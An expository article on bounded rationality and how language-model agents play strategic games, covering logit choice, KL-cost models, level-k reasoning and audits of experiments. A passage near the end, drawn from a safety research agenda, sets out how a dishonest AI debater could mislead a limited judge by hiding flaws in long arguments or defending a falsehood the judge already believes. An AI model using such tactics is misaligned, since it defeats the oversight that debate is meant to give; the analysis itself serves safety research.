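# Bounded rationality and the behaviour of language-model agents in strategic and cooperative settings

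## Games, language-model agents and the limits of rational choice

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits on computation, memory, attention or information, which leads to systematic departures from optimal play. Economists and psychologists developed the idea to describe people and firms. It now also applies to language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) to read a description of a situation and pick an action. These agents bargain, set prices, draw on shared resources and write software alongside other agents, so each agent's results depend partly on what the others do.

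Game theory is the mathematical study of strategic choices. Its standard results assume that players calculate perfectly, which language models do not. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination (they fail to cooperate although they share a goal), conflict (they fail to cooperate because their goals differ) and collusion (they cooperate where they should not, as when sellers in a market keep prices high together). Predicting which of these failures will occur in a group of agents requires both the theory of perfect players and some account of how real players fall short of it.

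### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats. To have a model play a game, an experimenter describes the game in text. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) defines a "text agent" as a system that takes in a description of the game, a statement of its role and a history of what it has observed and done, and returns an action. Before the action, the model may write a chain of thought, intermediate text in which it works through the problem, and the action then depends on this text too. Models trained to write long chains of thought before answering are called reasoning models.

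A language-model policy is the probability distribution over actions that a model produces for a particular prompt and history. Nobody writes this policy down in advance, so researchers have to estimate it by giving the model the same prompt and history many times. Hayler and colleagues did this with a small game called Cat and Dog, in which Alice sees an animal and Bob guesses whether it is a cat or a dog. They share one score, gaining 10 points for a right guess and losing 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can decline to guess and gain 0.5 points.

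The researchers gave each model the same game state 100 times and counted the answers. Then they renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", and in another test translated the whole description into German. The models' policies changed even though the payoffs stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT models paid to remove the wall more often once the lights had colours, while Qwen3-14B, a small open model, ended the game early more often, and more often still in German. Any account of how a model plays a game therefore has to specify the prompt.

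*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) builds each player's system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation) from a framing of the situation, an experimental treatment, the payoffs and a shared ending that tells the player to aim for a high total score. Six framings, four games and two treatments make 48 templates. An agent's memory is also text in the prompt, so the model has no record of earlier rounds unless the surrounding program pastes them in. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares agents with and without such a record over 100 rounds, and an agent without one is in effect playing 100 separate games.

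### Payoffs, best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes the others will do. In the example of Alice and Bob, suppose that Bob always guesses, and that he reads Alice's light as she intends with probability p. Her expected payoff from signalling is then 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Removing the wall always gives her 5, so signalling is better only if p is above 3/4. If they have never agreed on a code, p is about one half and signalling has an expected payoff of about zero, so Alice's best response is to remove the wall.

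An action is dominated if some other action earns more whatever the others do. A player can reject a dominated action without any beliefs about the other players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. A game can have several equilibria. In Cat and Dog, "light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are both equilibria worth the full 10, and two strangers cannot use the concept of equilibrium to choose between them.

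The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, and a bad one. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, with the following payoffs, the row player's first:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row player defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. It earns 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Uncertainty about the other player's choice does not change this gain. If the other cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 2q on average and defecting earns 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1. Cooperation is therefore dominated, so both players defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating. A game in which each player gains by defecting, but all would be better off if all cooperated, is called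 a social dilemma. The payoffs vary between studies. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), for example, gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and a lone defector 5, so defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player decides how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. If four players have 10 each and the multiplier is 2, each unit in the pot returns only half a unit to the player who gave it but two units to the group as a whole. Each player ends with 20 if everyone gives everything and 10 if nobody gives, but a free rider among three full contributors ends with 25.

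The analysis so far covers one-shot play, a single round between players who will not meet again. In repeated play, the same players play the same game many times, and a strategy becomes a plan that specifies an action for every possible history of play. Defecting in one round may then lead the other player to stop cooperating in later rounds, so the payoff table alone no longer determines what a player should do.

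### What the players know

Alice's sighting of the animal is private information, which only some players have. Public information, such as a posted price or a popularity count, is visible to everyone. For a fact to be common knowledge, everyone must also know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This distinction is easy to overlook with language models because each agent reads its own prompt. Two agents may receive the same payoff table and still have no reason to assume that the other has it. To make the table common knowledge, an experimenter has to state in both prompts that all players have received this same text. Level-k reasoning models how many steps an agent then follows in the chain of "what the other expects me to expect".

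Bayes's rule gives how a belief should change when new evidence arrives. The new probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses. For example, a player might give even odds to two kinds of partner, a friendly one who cooperates 90% of the time and a selfish one who cooperates 30% of the time. If the partner cooperates, the friendly hypothesis has weight 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the selfish one 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the probability that the partner is friendly rises to 0.45 / 0.60, or 75%. If the player had started at 20%, the same observation would have raised the probability to only about 43%.

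People often do not update this way. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist whose work is discussed in the next part, reviewed the early experiments in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's subjects seemed to ignore both the prior odds and the reliability of the evidence, while subjects in studies that Ward Edwards reviewed stayed too close to their priors. People therefore err in more than one direction, which matters when judging whether a model's errors are "human-like".

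### Simon's bounded rationality

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that the "economic man" of standard theory must attach a payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know either what each action will lead to or how probable each result is. Simon found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity carry out such computations. He wanted a replacement that fitted the information and computing power organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the phrase "bounded rationality" to a text of his from 1957.

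Simon's running example is a person selling a house who receives offers one day at a time and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. The optimal minimum price for today equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Finding it requires the probability distribution of offers for every later day and a calculation that runs backward from the last day. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price and adjusts it in response to the offers until one is good enough. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) describes this as search plus satisficing, which means looking through the options until one meets an aspiration level, then stopping. The aspiration level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

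Simon roughly estimated that, from the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves. Looking for a move that leads to a clearly won position, rather than for the best move, could reduce the number to examine to fewer than 100.

The economist Gary Becker counted any deviation from utility maximisation as irrational, which would include satisficing. Simon remarked in the lecture that Becker's term therefore covers everything Simon called bounded rationality. But a satisficer has the same goals as a maximiser. Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, writes that such a person accepts good-enough options "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". In Simon's 1976 terms, behaviour is substantively rational if it suits the player's goals in the given situation, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate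 deliberation. Someone who finds the best chess move by tossing a coin is substantively rational on that occasion but not procedurally rational.

Limited players also make systematic errors, not just random ones. When experimenters showed people a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols were X and asked them to predict each symbol, most guessed X about 70% of the time, as if there were a pattern to find. That strategy is right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, compared with 70% for always guessing X.

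Milton Friedman's answer to Simon was that the gap between a satisfactory choice and the best one is too small to matter. George Stigler treated search as one more cost, so that a buyer who stops looking when another hour would cost more than it gains is still maximising. Simon replied to Stigler that working out the costs and returns of further search can be harder than the original problem. With a language model, the cost is easy to measure by counting tokens, but the gain from another thousand tokens of reasoning is about as hard to know in advance as Simon supposed.

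Limits on rationality can also help players cooperate. Simon reports a result by the economist Roy Radner that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be stable between players who aim for a satisfactory payoff rather than the highest one. With the payoffs above, two players who both regard 2 as good enough have no reason to try for 3.

How much of this applies to AI agents is an open problem. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that forecasts of powerful systems now combine extrapolation from existing models with optimal strategies for players with unlimited or limited computing power. It asks whether behavioural economics would predict something different. A language model's limits differ from a house seller's. It can keep thousands of past moves word for word in its prompt, but, as with the renamed lights, a change of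 wording that doesn't affect the payoffs can alter its choice.

### Error, preference or misreading

An agent that cooperates with a stranger in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma may have reasoned badly. For example, it may have compared the payoff of 2 from mutual cooperation with the payoff of 1 from mutual defection, as if its own choice determined the other player's.

Alternatively, the agent may be reasoning soundly from an unusual preference. In the matrix above, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2. An agent that values each point of the other player's payoff at more than half a point of its own should cooperate every time.

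The agent may also have misread the prompt. If it takes the numbers for years in prison, cooperating gets it 2 years instead of 3 when the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of 1 when the other player defects, so cooperation is the dominant choice. The agent makes the same move in all these cases, but better reasoning would not always change it. Better reasoning would help with the error but not alter the preference, and it would help with the misreading only if it led the model to reread the rules.

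Language models sometimes misread a game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) used a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs stated as penalties to be minimised. When the prompt was in Vietnamese and the penalties were scaled down to a tenth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and now old model, appeared to maximise them. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports a subtler case, a trading game whose description omitted two rules that common sense would supply. Models computed the next state as though the missing rules were there. But when asked directly whether the description had mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission.

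Preferences can come from the prompt as well. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) assigns agents roles such as industrialist or environmental activist and finds that these personas lead them away from the choices the stated payoffs favour. One test condition tells agents to put the numerical payoff first, to see whether this weakens the effect. It is harder to establish what preferences a model has without a persona. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which models choose much as textbook maximisers would, and other work that disputes whether their preferences are stable. They argue that training rewards only approximate what designers want, so even if an agent is an optimiser, "we cannot be sure what" it optimises.

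One way to distinguish the explanations is to change something that should matter under only one of them. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran 50-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of older open models. Three larger models cooperated in every round, but when the two actions were renamed Circle and Square, their cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. A preference for cooperation based on concern for the other player's payoff should not have changed with the names. The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected, as perfect players would in theory. It cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task, so its defection apparently did not come from calculating payoffs either.

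The larger models defected more when asked for a chain of thought. The prompt itself named mutual defection as the equilibrium, so they may partly have been following that hint, and the change is not clear evidence that their cooperation had been an error. More reasoning also does not always help. In Cat and Dog, Hayler and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pay for the wall more often, but was associated with worse coordination in some smaller models.

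The written reasoning does not settle the question. In one failed game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, and then chose one. GPT-5.2, as Bob, described the opposite code as the natural convention. This could be poor reasoning about a partner or a failure to notice that no convention existed. The models' strong aversion to the 5-point cost also made this outcome more likely. Hayler and colleagues say that the game alone is not enough to distinguish between the reasoning failures.

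One statistical approach is to estimate preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an analyst who assumes perfect maximisation will mistake every systematic error for a preference. It fits both kinds of parameter at once to choices from the public goods game and two other social dilemmas. This requires an explicit model of imperfect choice, such as quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

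## Formal models of a limited decision-maker

In the logit, the usual form of quantal response, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ exp(λu(a′)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a and the sum runs over every available action. The parameter λ is the player's precision. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) gives its two extremes: at λ = 0 the player picks uniformly at random, and as λ goes to infinity the choice becomes a best response. In between, cheap mistakes are common and expensive ones are rare.

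In the prisoner's dilemma tabulated earlier, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so the formula reduces to P(cooperate) = 1/(1 + e^λ). This probability is 0.50 at λ = 0, 0.27 at λ = 1 and 0.05 at λ = 3.

In most games the value of an action also depends on how noisily the other players choose. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines an equilibrium in which all players respond noisily and correctly anticipate the noise in everyone else's play. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's version of the dilemma, defecting yields 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. If both players cooperate with probability p, the average gain from defecting is 1 + p, so in the logit version p must satisfy p = 1/(1 + e^(λ(1+p))), where a higher λ means less noise. At λ = 1 the solution is about 0.23. McKelvey and Palfrey proved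 that such an equilibrium always exists, and that the logit version approaches Nash equilibria as the noise disappears and usually selects just one. This selection cannot help Alice and Bob choose a light code in Cat and Dog, because the two codes are interchangeable.

A language model chooses tokens using the same formula as a logit player, but its scores reflect how likely each token is to come next, not what an action earns. To sample a token, the software exponentiates each candidate's score, after dividing it by the temperature, and then divides by the total of the exponentials. Temperature therefore corresponds to 1/λ. Suppose a model answers "cooperate" 90% of the time at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 9:1 to 81:1, so the model cooperates about 99% of the time. The equivalent change for a logit player, doubling λ, would make it defect more, because defecting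 earns more.

The logit formula also cannot produce cooperation above 50% in this game, because λ is never negative, yet the three larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated in every round. An analyst could fit this result by assuming a different kind of noise, but that makes the model too flexible. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions the equilibrium can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any game described by a payoff table. A good fit is therefore informative only if the analyst fixed the payoffs and the form of the noise beforehand.

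### A cost for leaving the default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use a prior to give the probability of each action before the agent considers the payoffs, and they assign a cost to moving away from that prior. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is higher for less probable outcomes. Only a logarithm satisfies these three conditions. For example, singling out one of eight equally likely options has three times the cost of singling out one of two. They compare this to a piston pushing a gas molecule into a smaller part of its box, which takes work that grows by the same logarithm.

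The agent then picks the policy p that maximises

Σ p(a)u(a) − β Σ p(a) log(p(a)/prior(a)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy is from the prior, and β is the price of each unit of it. (Ortega and Braun's own β is the reciprocal of this one.) The solution is

p(a) ∝ prior(a) · exp(u(a)/β).

If the prior makes all actions equally likely, this is the logit formula with λ = 1/β.

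If the player in the first prisoner's dilemma has a prior of 0.9 on cooperating, the prior odds are 9:1, and the payoffs multiply them by e^(−1/β). At β = 1 the odds fall to 3.3:1, so the player cooperates with probability 0.77. At β = 1/3 the probability is 0.31. Switching to certain defection would not be worthwhile at β = 1, because it would raise the expected payoff by 0.9 but incur a penalty of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

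This formula suits a language model better than the plain logit, because training on human text gives the model something like a prior. Renaming the actions Circle and Square can change that prior without changing the payoffs, so the formula allows the model's choices to change too. The formula also allows a limited player to cooperate most of the time.

Researchers see only the final choices, not the prior. A cooperation rate of 77% fits equally well with a prior of 0.9 and β = 1 or a prior of 0.8 and β = 5.3. Doubling every payoff would distinguish the two cases, since cooperation would fall to 55% in the first case but only to 73% in the second. This test assumes that the larger numbers in the prompt don't also change the prior, an assumption that is doubtful for a language model.

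KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much thinking an agent does. It is zero when a model writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning and then keeps its default, but large when a model switches immediately because of a hint in the prompt.

### The same formula in training

*A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) describes Ortega and Braun's cost term as a regularisation, which in machine learning means a penalty that restrains an optimiser. Developers use the same penalty when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, many training methods subtract β times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The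 problem is the one Ortega and Braun solved, with the reference model as the prior and the grader's score r as the payoff. The best policy for answer y to prompt x is therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Such a model does not necessarily play games as a boundedly rational agent in Ortega and Braun's sense. The score r rates an answer during training, whereas the payoff of the game is a number in the prompt, and an answer that raises one can lower the other. Suppose cooperating lowers the model's payoff by 1 point, but the grader scores a cooperative answer 1 point higher because it sounds considerate. If the reference model cooperates half the time and β is 1/3, the trained model cooperates 95% of the time. An analyst who fitted the logit formula to the game's payoffs would need a λ of −3.

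In Ortega and Braun's theory, β reflects the agent's limited resources, whereas in training, developers choose β to keep the model close to its starting point. The formula also describes only the optimum, which real training may not reach. The analogy is exact only if developers train the model to that optimum on the game in question and use the game's own payoffs as the score.

### Limits on computation

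Neither formula includes computation. Bounded optimality, an idea from AI research, does include it. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that would perform best on average, given its particular machine and the range of situations it will meet. The program may still choose badly in some of those situations. Simon's house seller, who adjusts the asking price by a rule of thumb, may be running the best program available to someone with little time.

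For a language model, the machine would be the network's architecture together with a limit on tokens, and the program would be its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A bad move in one game does not prove that the model falls short of bounded optimality, because better play there might require worse performance elsewhere. This possible trade-off also makes bounded optimality hard to test, since nobody can search all possible weights to find the best program. Training selects weights that score well on the training tasks, which may differ greatly from the games a researcher later chooses.

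Games with costly computation subtract the cost of computation from the player's payoff. Suppose a buyer can decline a deal and earn 1, or accept it and earn 10 if a claim in the contract is true but lose 10 if it is false. The buyer thinks both cases are equally likely, so accepting without checking is worth 0, which is less than declining. A buyer who checks first can accept if the claim is true and decline if it is false. This is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 minus the cost of checking, so it is the best option if that cost is below 4.5. If the seller makes the contract long enough to raise the cost above 4.5, the buyer's best response changes from checking to declining.

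Penalising players for the computation they use can leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors without such penalties, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Against such an opponent, every move earns the same on average. If randomising is penalised more than playing a fixed move, a player does better by always playing rock, the opponent then does better with paper, and no pair of strategies is stable. The reverse is probably true for a language model, since sampling lets it randomise with almost no extra computation (though not necessarily with the right probabilities), while comparing moves carefully uses up tokens. A theory that penalises computation should therefore base the penalties on the machine it describes.

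### Limited lookahead and changing preferences

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, offers a definition made for language models. An agent consists of a model, a set of permitted prompts, a computing budget, an effective lookahead k*, and a rule that gives, for each prompt, a probability distribution over valuations (how much each outcome is worth to the agent). Lookahead here means moves ahead in the game, not the steps of level-k reasoning. The agent is (k*, ε)-rational if it meets three conditions:

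- It evaluates every contingency up to k* steps ahead correctly.
- It may depart from optimal play where the game requires looking further.
- Among strategies within its horizon, it departs from the best response with probability at most ε.

The first and third conditions are compatible only if an agent can evaluate its options correctly and still choose the wrong one. Guo's measurements count how often a model's play differs from the optimal strategy, so they cannot show whether the model evaluated its options incorrectly or evaluated them correctly and then chose the wrong one.

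The evidence comes from 500 instances of games in GTBench, a set of game-playing tests. The estimated ε is 0.157 for GPT-4, 0.127 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.207 for Llama-3-70B and 0.220 for Mixtral-8x22B, all models from 2023 and 2024. Guo sets k* to 2 for all four rather than estimating it from their play, so the figures are error rates at an assumed depth. They are also averages over these games, so GPT-4's error rate in another game could exceed 0.157. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where two steps of lookahead are more than enough, an agent with GPT-4's ε that valued only its own points would defect at least 84% of the time. A model that cooperates in every round can fit the definition only if its valuations include something other than its own points.

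Guo uses the prompt-dependent valuations to argue that a classic auction design, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, fails for language models. In this mechanism, participants report their valuations, and each pays for the loss their presence causes the others. With a single item for sale, the winner pays the highest losing bid, and nobody can gain by misreporting. Guo's theorem is that an agent would gain by misreporting under some assignment of prompts. However, the proof reverses the sign of the payment. With its formula, the winner of the single item would receive the highest losing bid instead of paying it, so a bidder who hardly wants the item gains by exaggerating. With the usual sign, an agent's payoff equals the group's total value minus an amount the agent cannot influence. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest reported total, so once the prompt has fixed the agent's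 valuation, reporting it honestly is still best.

A different problem remains if the same model values outcomes differently under two prompts. The mechanism will respond to whichever valuation the prompt produced, which may not match what the agent's owner wants. Because prompts change play so much, it seems right to treat the prompt as part of the agent. But if the valuations can be anything, every choice is a best response under some valuation. Haile and colleagues found the same excess flexibility in quantal response, and the remedy is the same. Researchers would have to measure the valuations separately and then use them to predict the choices.

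### What a fitted λ measures

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, warn against treating the λ fitted to a model's choices as a rationality score. They reached this view after re-examining their own data from 1,855 games among seven models. The first version of their paper compared the fitted values with human ranges. The corrected version deletes the comparison and treats λ as a summary of fit that depends on the payoffs and the model.

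In one of the games, which is about bluffing, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and then claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 and the honest player gains 2. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players who hold a 1 or a 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest, so players with a 3 or lower bluff two-thirds of the time.

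For five of the models, λ could be estimated in both the bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It ranged from 0.53 to 1.11 in the bluffing game, which is usually read as moderate rationality, and was 0 for all five in the dilemma, which is usually read as random choice. But models with genuine responses cooperated in at least 85% of rounds in the dilemma, so they were not choosing at random. An estimate of exactly zero means that the chosen actions were on average no better than the alternatives, according to the utility formula used in the fitting. That formula may have been the wrong one for these models.

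The fitted λ also depends on the units of the payoffs. If an experimenter multiplies every payoff by ten and the model behaves as before, λ falls to a tenth. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also report a version of λ that corrects for the size of the payoffs, but this does not remove the effect of sampling temperature, which has the same mathematical form. It also does not correct the utility formula, which for the bluffing game still used payoffs from an earlier description that the players never faced. More data would not help much, because the method recovered λ well, except near zero, when the researchers simulated players who followed their formula.

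They also tested how well quantal response predicted new choices. For players holding a 3 or lower, they compared it with a non-strategic rule that assumes the model bluffs at a fixed rate. The last two columns of the table give the geometric mean probability that each method assigned to the model's actual choice in games left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

| Model | λ, bluffing game | Bluff rate with a 3 or lower | Fixed rate | Quantal response |
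|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 11% | 70% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63% | 52% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73% | 54% | 50% |

The quantal response model predicted about as well as a coin flip. GPT-4o-mini has the highest λ in the table but is the furthest from the equilibrium bluff rate of 67%. Claude Haiku 4.5 is close to that rate but does not follow the equilibrium strategy. It bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, the hand with which an equilibrium player never bluffs.

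The other two models had a more literal computational limit. Each response could use at most 1,024 tokens, and Kimi K2 Thinking often used them all on hidden reasoning before it could answer. In the bluffing game this happened in 1,274 of 1,280 turns, and the software silently recorded a claim of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma the software recorded an empty answer as defection. The first version of the paper interpreted these defections as "strategic defection timing" with a λ of 1.10. None of the formulas above describes a player that runs out of tokens before answering, so researchers who study reasoning models under a token limit need to count the empty answers before fitting any parameter.

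These models are small or older, and quantal response could still fit a newer one. A better utility formula could also improve the fit. But the result means that a λ of 1 doesn't represent the same amount of rationality in a model as in a group of students.

### Are human and model limits different in kind?

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that the comparison with people fails for a deeper reason. Behavioural economists often describe human play as a classical solution plus a correction, which Teo calls δ. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player offers a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 30%. In Teo's account, δ arises because people have too little computation to carry out the full classical calculation, so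 they rely on reference points and habits.

On this account, a language model's training text includes the textbook solutions to well-known games, so it can retrieve them without calculating. It therefore avoids the limit that produces δ in people, and its own δ should be close to zero. In unfamiliar games it has to compute and will make errors, but these should follow patterns in its training text. Teo extends the argument to reasoning models, which are limited by computing budget and context length (how much text they can take in at once), whereas people are limited by working memory, emotions and time pressure.

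The paper contains no experiments, but its table of earlier studies includes evidence against the claim about well-known games. Brookins and DeBacker found that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. The classical solution is 0%, so the model was further from it than people were, even though this is perhaps the most written-about game. They also found GPT-3.5 fairer than people in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the classical solution is to keep everything. Some other results fit the claim. Models choose closer to equilibrium than people in guessing games, and in one study of the ultimatum game, models with better reasoning moved towards the theoretical solution.

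Teo's paper allows level-k reasoning or quantal response as the classical baseline where Nash equilibrium is implausible. Both were built to describe limited players, however. If the baseline can already include human-like limits, it is unclear what δ adds or what would count as a model lacking δ.

The weaker claim, that people and models have different kinds of limits, is more plausible. Teo proposes four ways to check it:

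- whether δ varies with features of the game
- whether it is skewed in the direction that a human bias such as loss aversion would predict
- whether a player's move depends on its own previous move
- whether δ survives rewording, which Teo expects of people but not of models

Pechon-Elkins and Chun's data allow a rough version of the last check. They had two models play the bluffing game against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the same rules. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description and about 65% under the two drier ones, much as Teo would expect. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 58% and 59% under all three, which would count as human-like. The test is imperfect because only the original description used the word "bluff" and no people played the game. Teo also lists sensitivity to the wording of the options among the things δ might contain, so it is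 odd to expect human δ to be stable under rewording.

Ortega and Braun's formula suggests a less dramatic description of the difference. People and language models might both trade payoff against distance from a default, but with different defaults and different reasons for staying close to them. A model's default would come from its training text and the wording of the prompt, and a person's from experience and social habit. To distinguish this account from Teo's, researchers would need games whose solutions are not in the training data. Teo rightly asks them to check for those solutions before they run the models, since otherwise they could explain any awkward result by saying that the game was in the training data.

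### Which limits more powerful systems would keep

These formalisations imply different things about what happens as AI systems become more capable. If greater capability means a higher λ, play approaches Nash equilibrium and the theory of perfect players describes it better. If it means a lower β, the payoffs come to outweigh the prior, as when cooperation falls from 77% to 31% in the example above. In Guo's definition, k* could grow and ε could shrink while the valuations still depended on the prompt. Such a system would look further ahead, but its preferences would still come from its prompt, so better reasoning would not make it more predictable to someone who had not seen the prompt.

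In its research agenda, AISI asks how to model "more capable" when weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, and whether some ways of modelling it would make such supervision impossible. It raises the same question about debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Much of the existing theory treats bounded rationality as a limit on computation. AISI asks whether other formalisations would lead to different equilibria, and suggests studying cases in which both sides are limited but the supervisor is much more limited.

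A dishonest debater's best strategy may depend on how the judge's rationality is limited. If the judge has a limited computing budget, the debater should hide the flaw in an argument too long to check. A logit judge can read everything but compares the two cases noisily, so the debater should try to make them look equally strong. If the judge follows Ortega and Braun's formula, the debater should defend a falsehood that the judge already believes. With a prior of 0.9 on the false answer, the honest side's case has to be better by more than 2.2β before the judge is more likely than not to choose it. Shorter arguments would help the judge with a limited computing budget, but not the one who already believes the falsehood.

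## How many steps ahead agents reason about other players

Noise and defaults describe how a player chooses once it has some expectation about the others. Forming that expectation can take many steps, because the others are forming expectations too. In level-k reasoning, a player's level is the number of successive best responses it works out. A level-0 player does not reason about others, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on.

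The standard example is the beauty contest, in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from a 1936 passage by John Maynard Keynes, which *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) quotes. Keynes compared professional investors to newspaper readers who win a prize by picking the faces that the other readers will find prettiest.

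If level-0 players choose at random, their guesses average 50. A level-1 player guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. A level-k player guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which falls below 1 at level 10. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because if everyone chose the same higher number, any player could win alone by guessing slightly lower.

A lower guess isn't necessarily better. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) recounts that people's first guesses in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments clustered near 37. Two-thirds of 37 is about 25, so a level-2 player would do well in that crowd and an equilibrium player would lose.

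In the cognitive hierarchy model, a step-k player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower steps, rather than all exactly one level lower. The mixture is weighted by a Poisson distribution whose single parameter, τ, is the average number of steps in the population. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) gives the example of τ = 1.5, in which a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. That player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of it, 26.7. A step-3 player guesses 23.9, far above the level-3 guess of 14.8, because that player still expects some people to choose at random.

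### What a low guess is evidence of

Both models depend on the assumed starting point. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) used people's written messages to estimate what they believed about level-0 players. Among 35 people in the two-thirds game, the median belief was 50, which supports the usual assumption, but the mean was 57.6 and beliefs ranged from 0 to 100. Someone who starts from 75 and takes two steps guesses 33.3, the same as someone who starts from 50 and takes one.

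Language models pose a further problem because the game is famous. Textbooks and papers state the rules, the equilibrium of 0 and the sequence 50, 33, 22. A model that answers 0 or 22 may have reasoned its way there step by step, or it may have recognised the game and recalled a number that usually appears near it. Teo relays a finding by Alekseenko and colleagues that frontier models of 2025 guessed around 18, between levels 2 and 3. The guess alone can't show whether the models used reasoning or recall.

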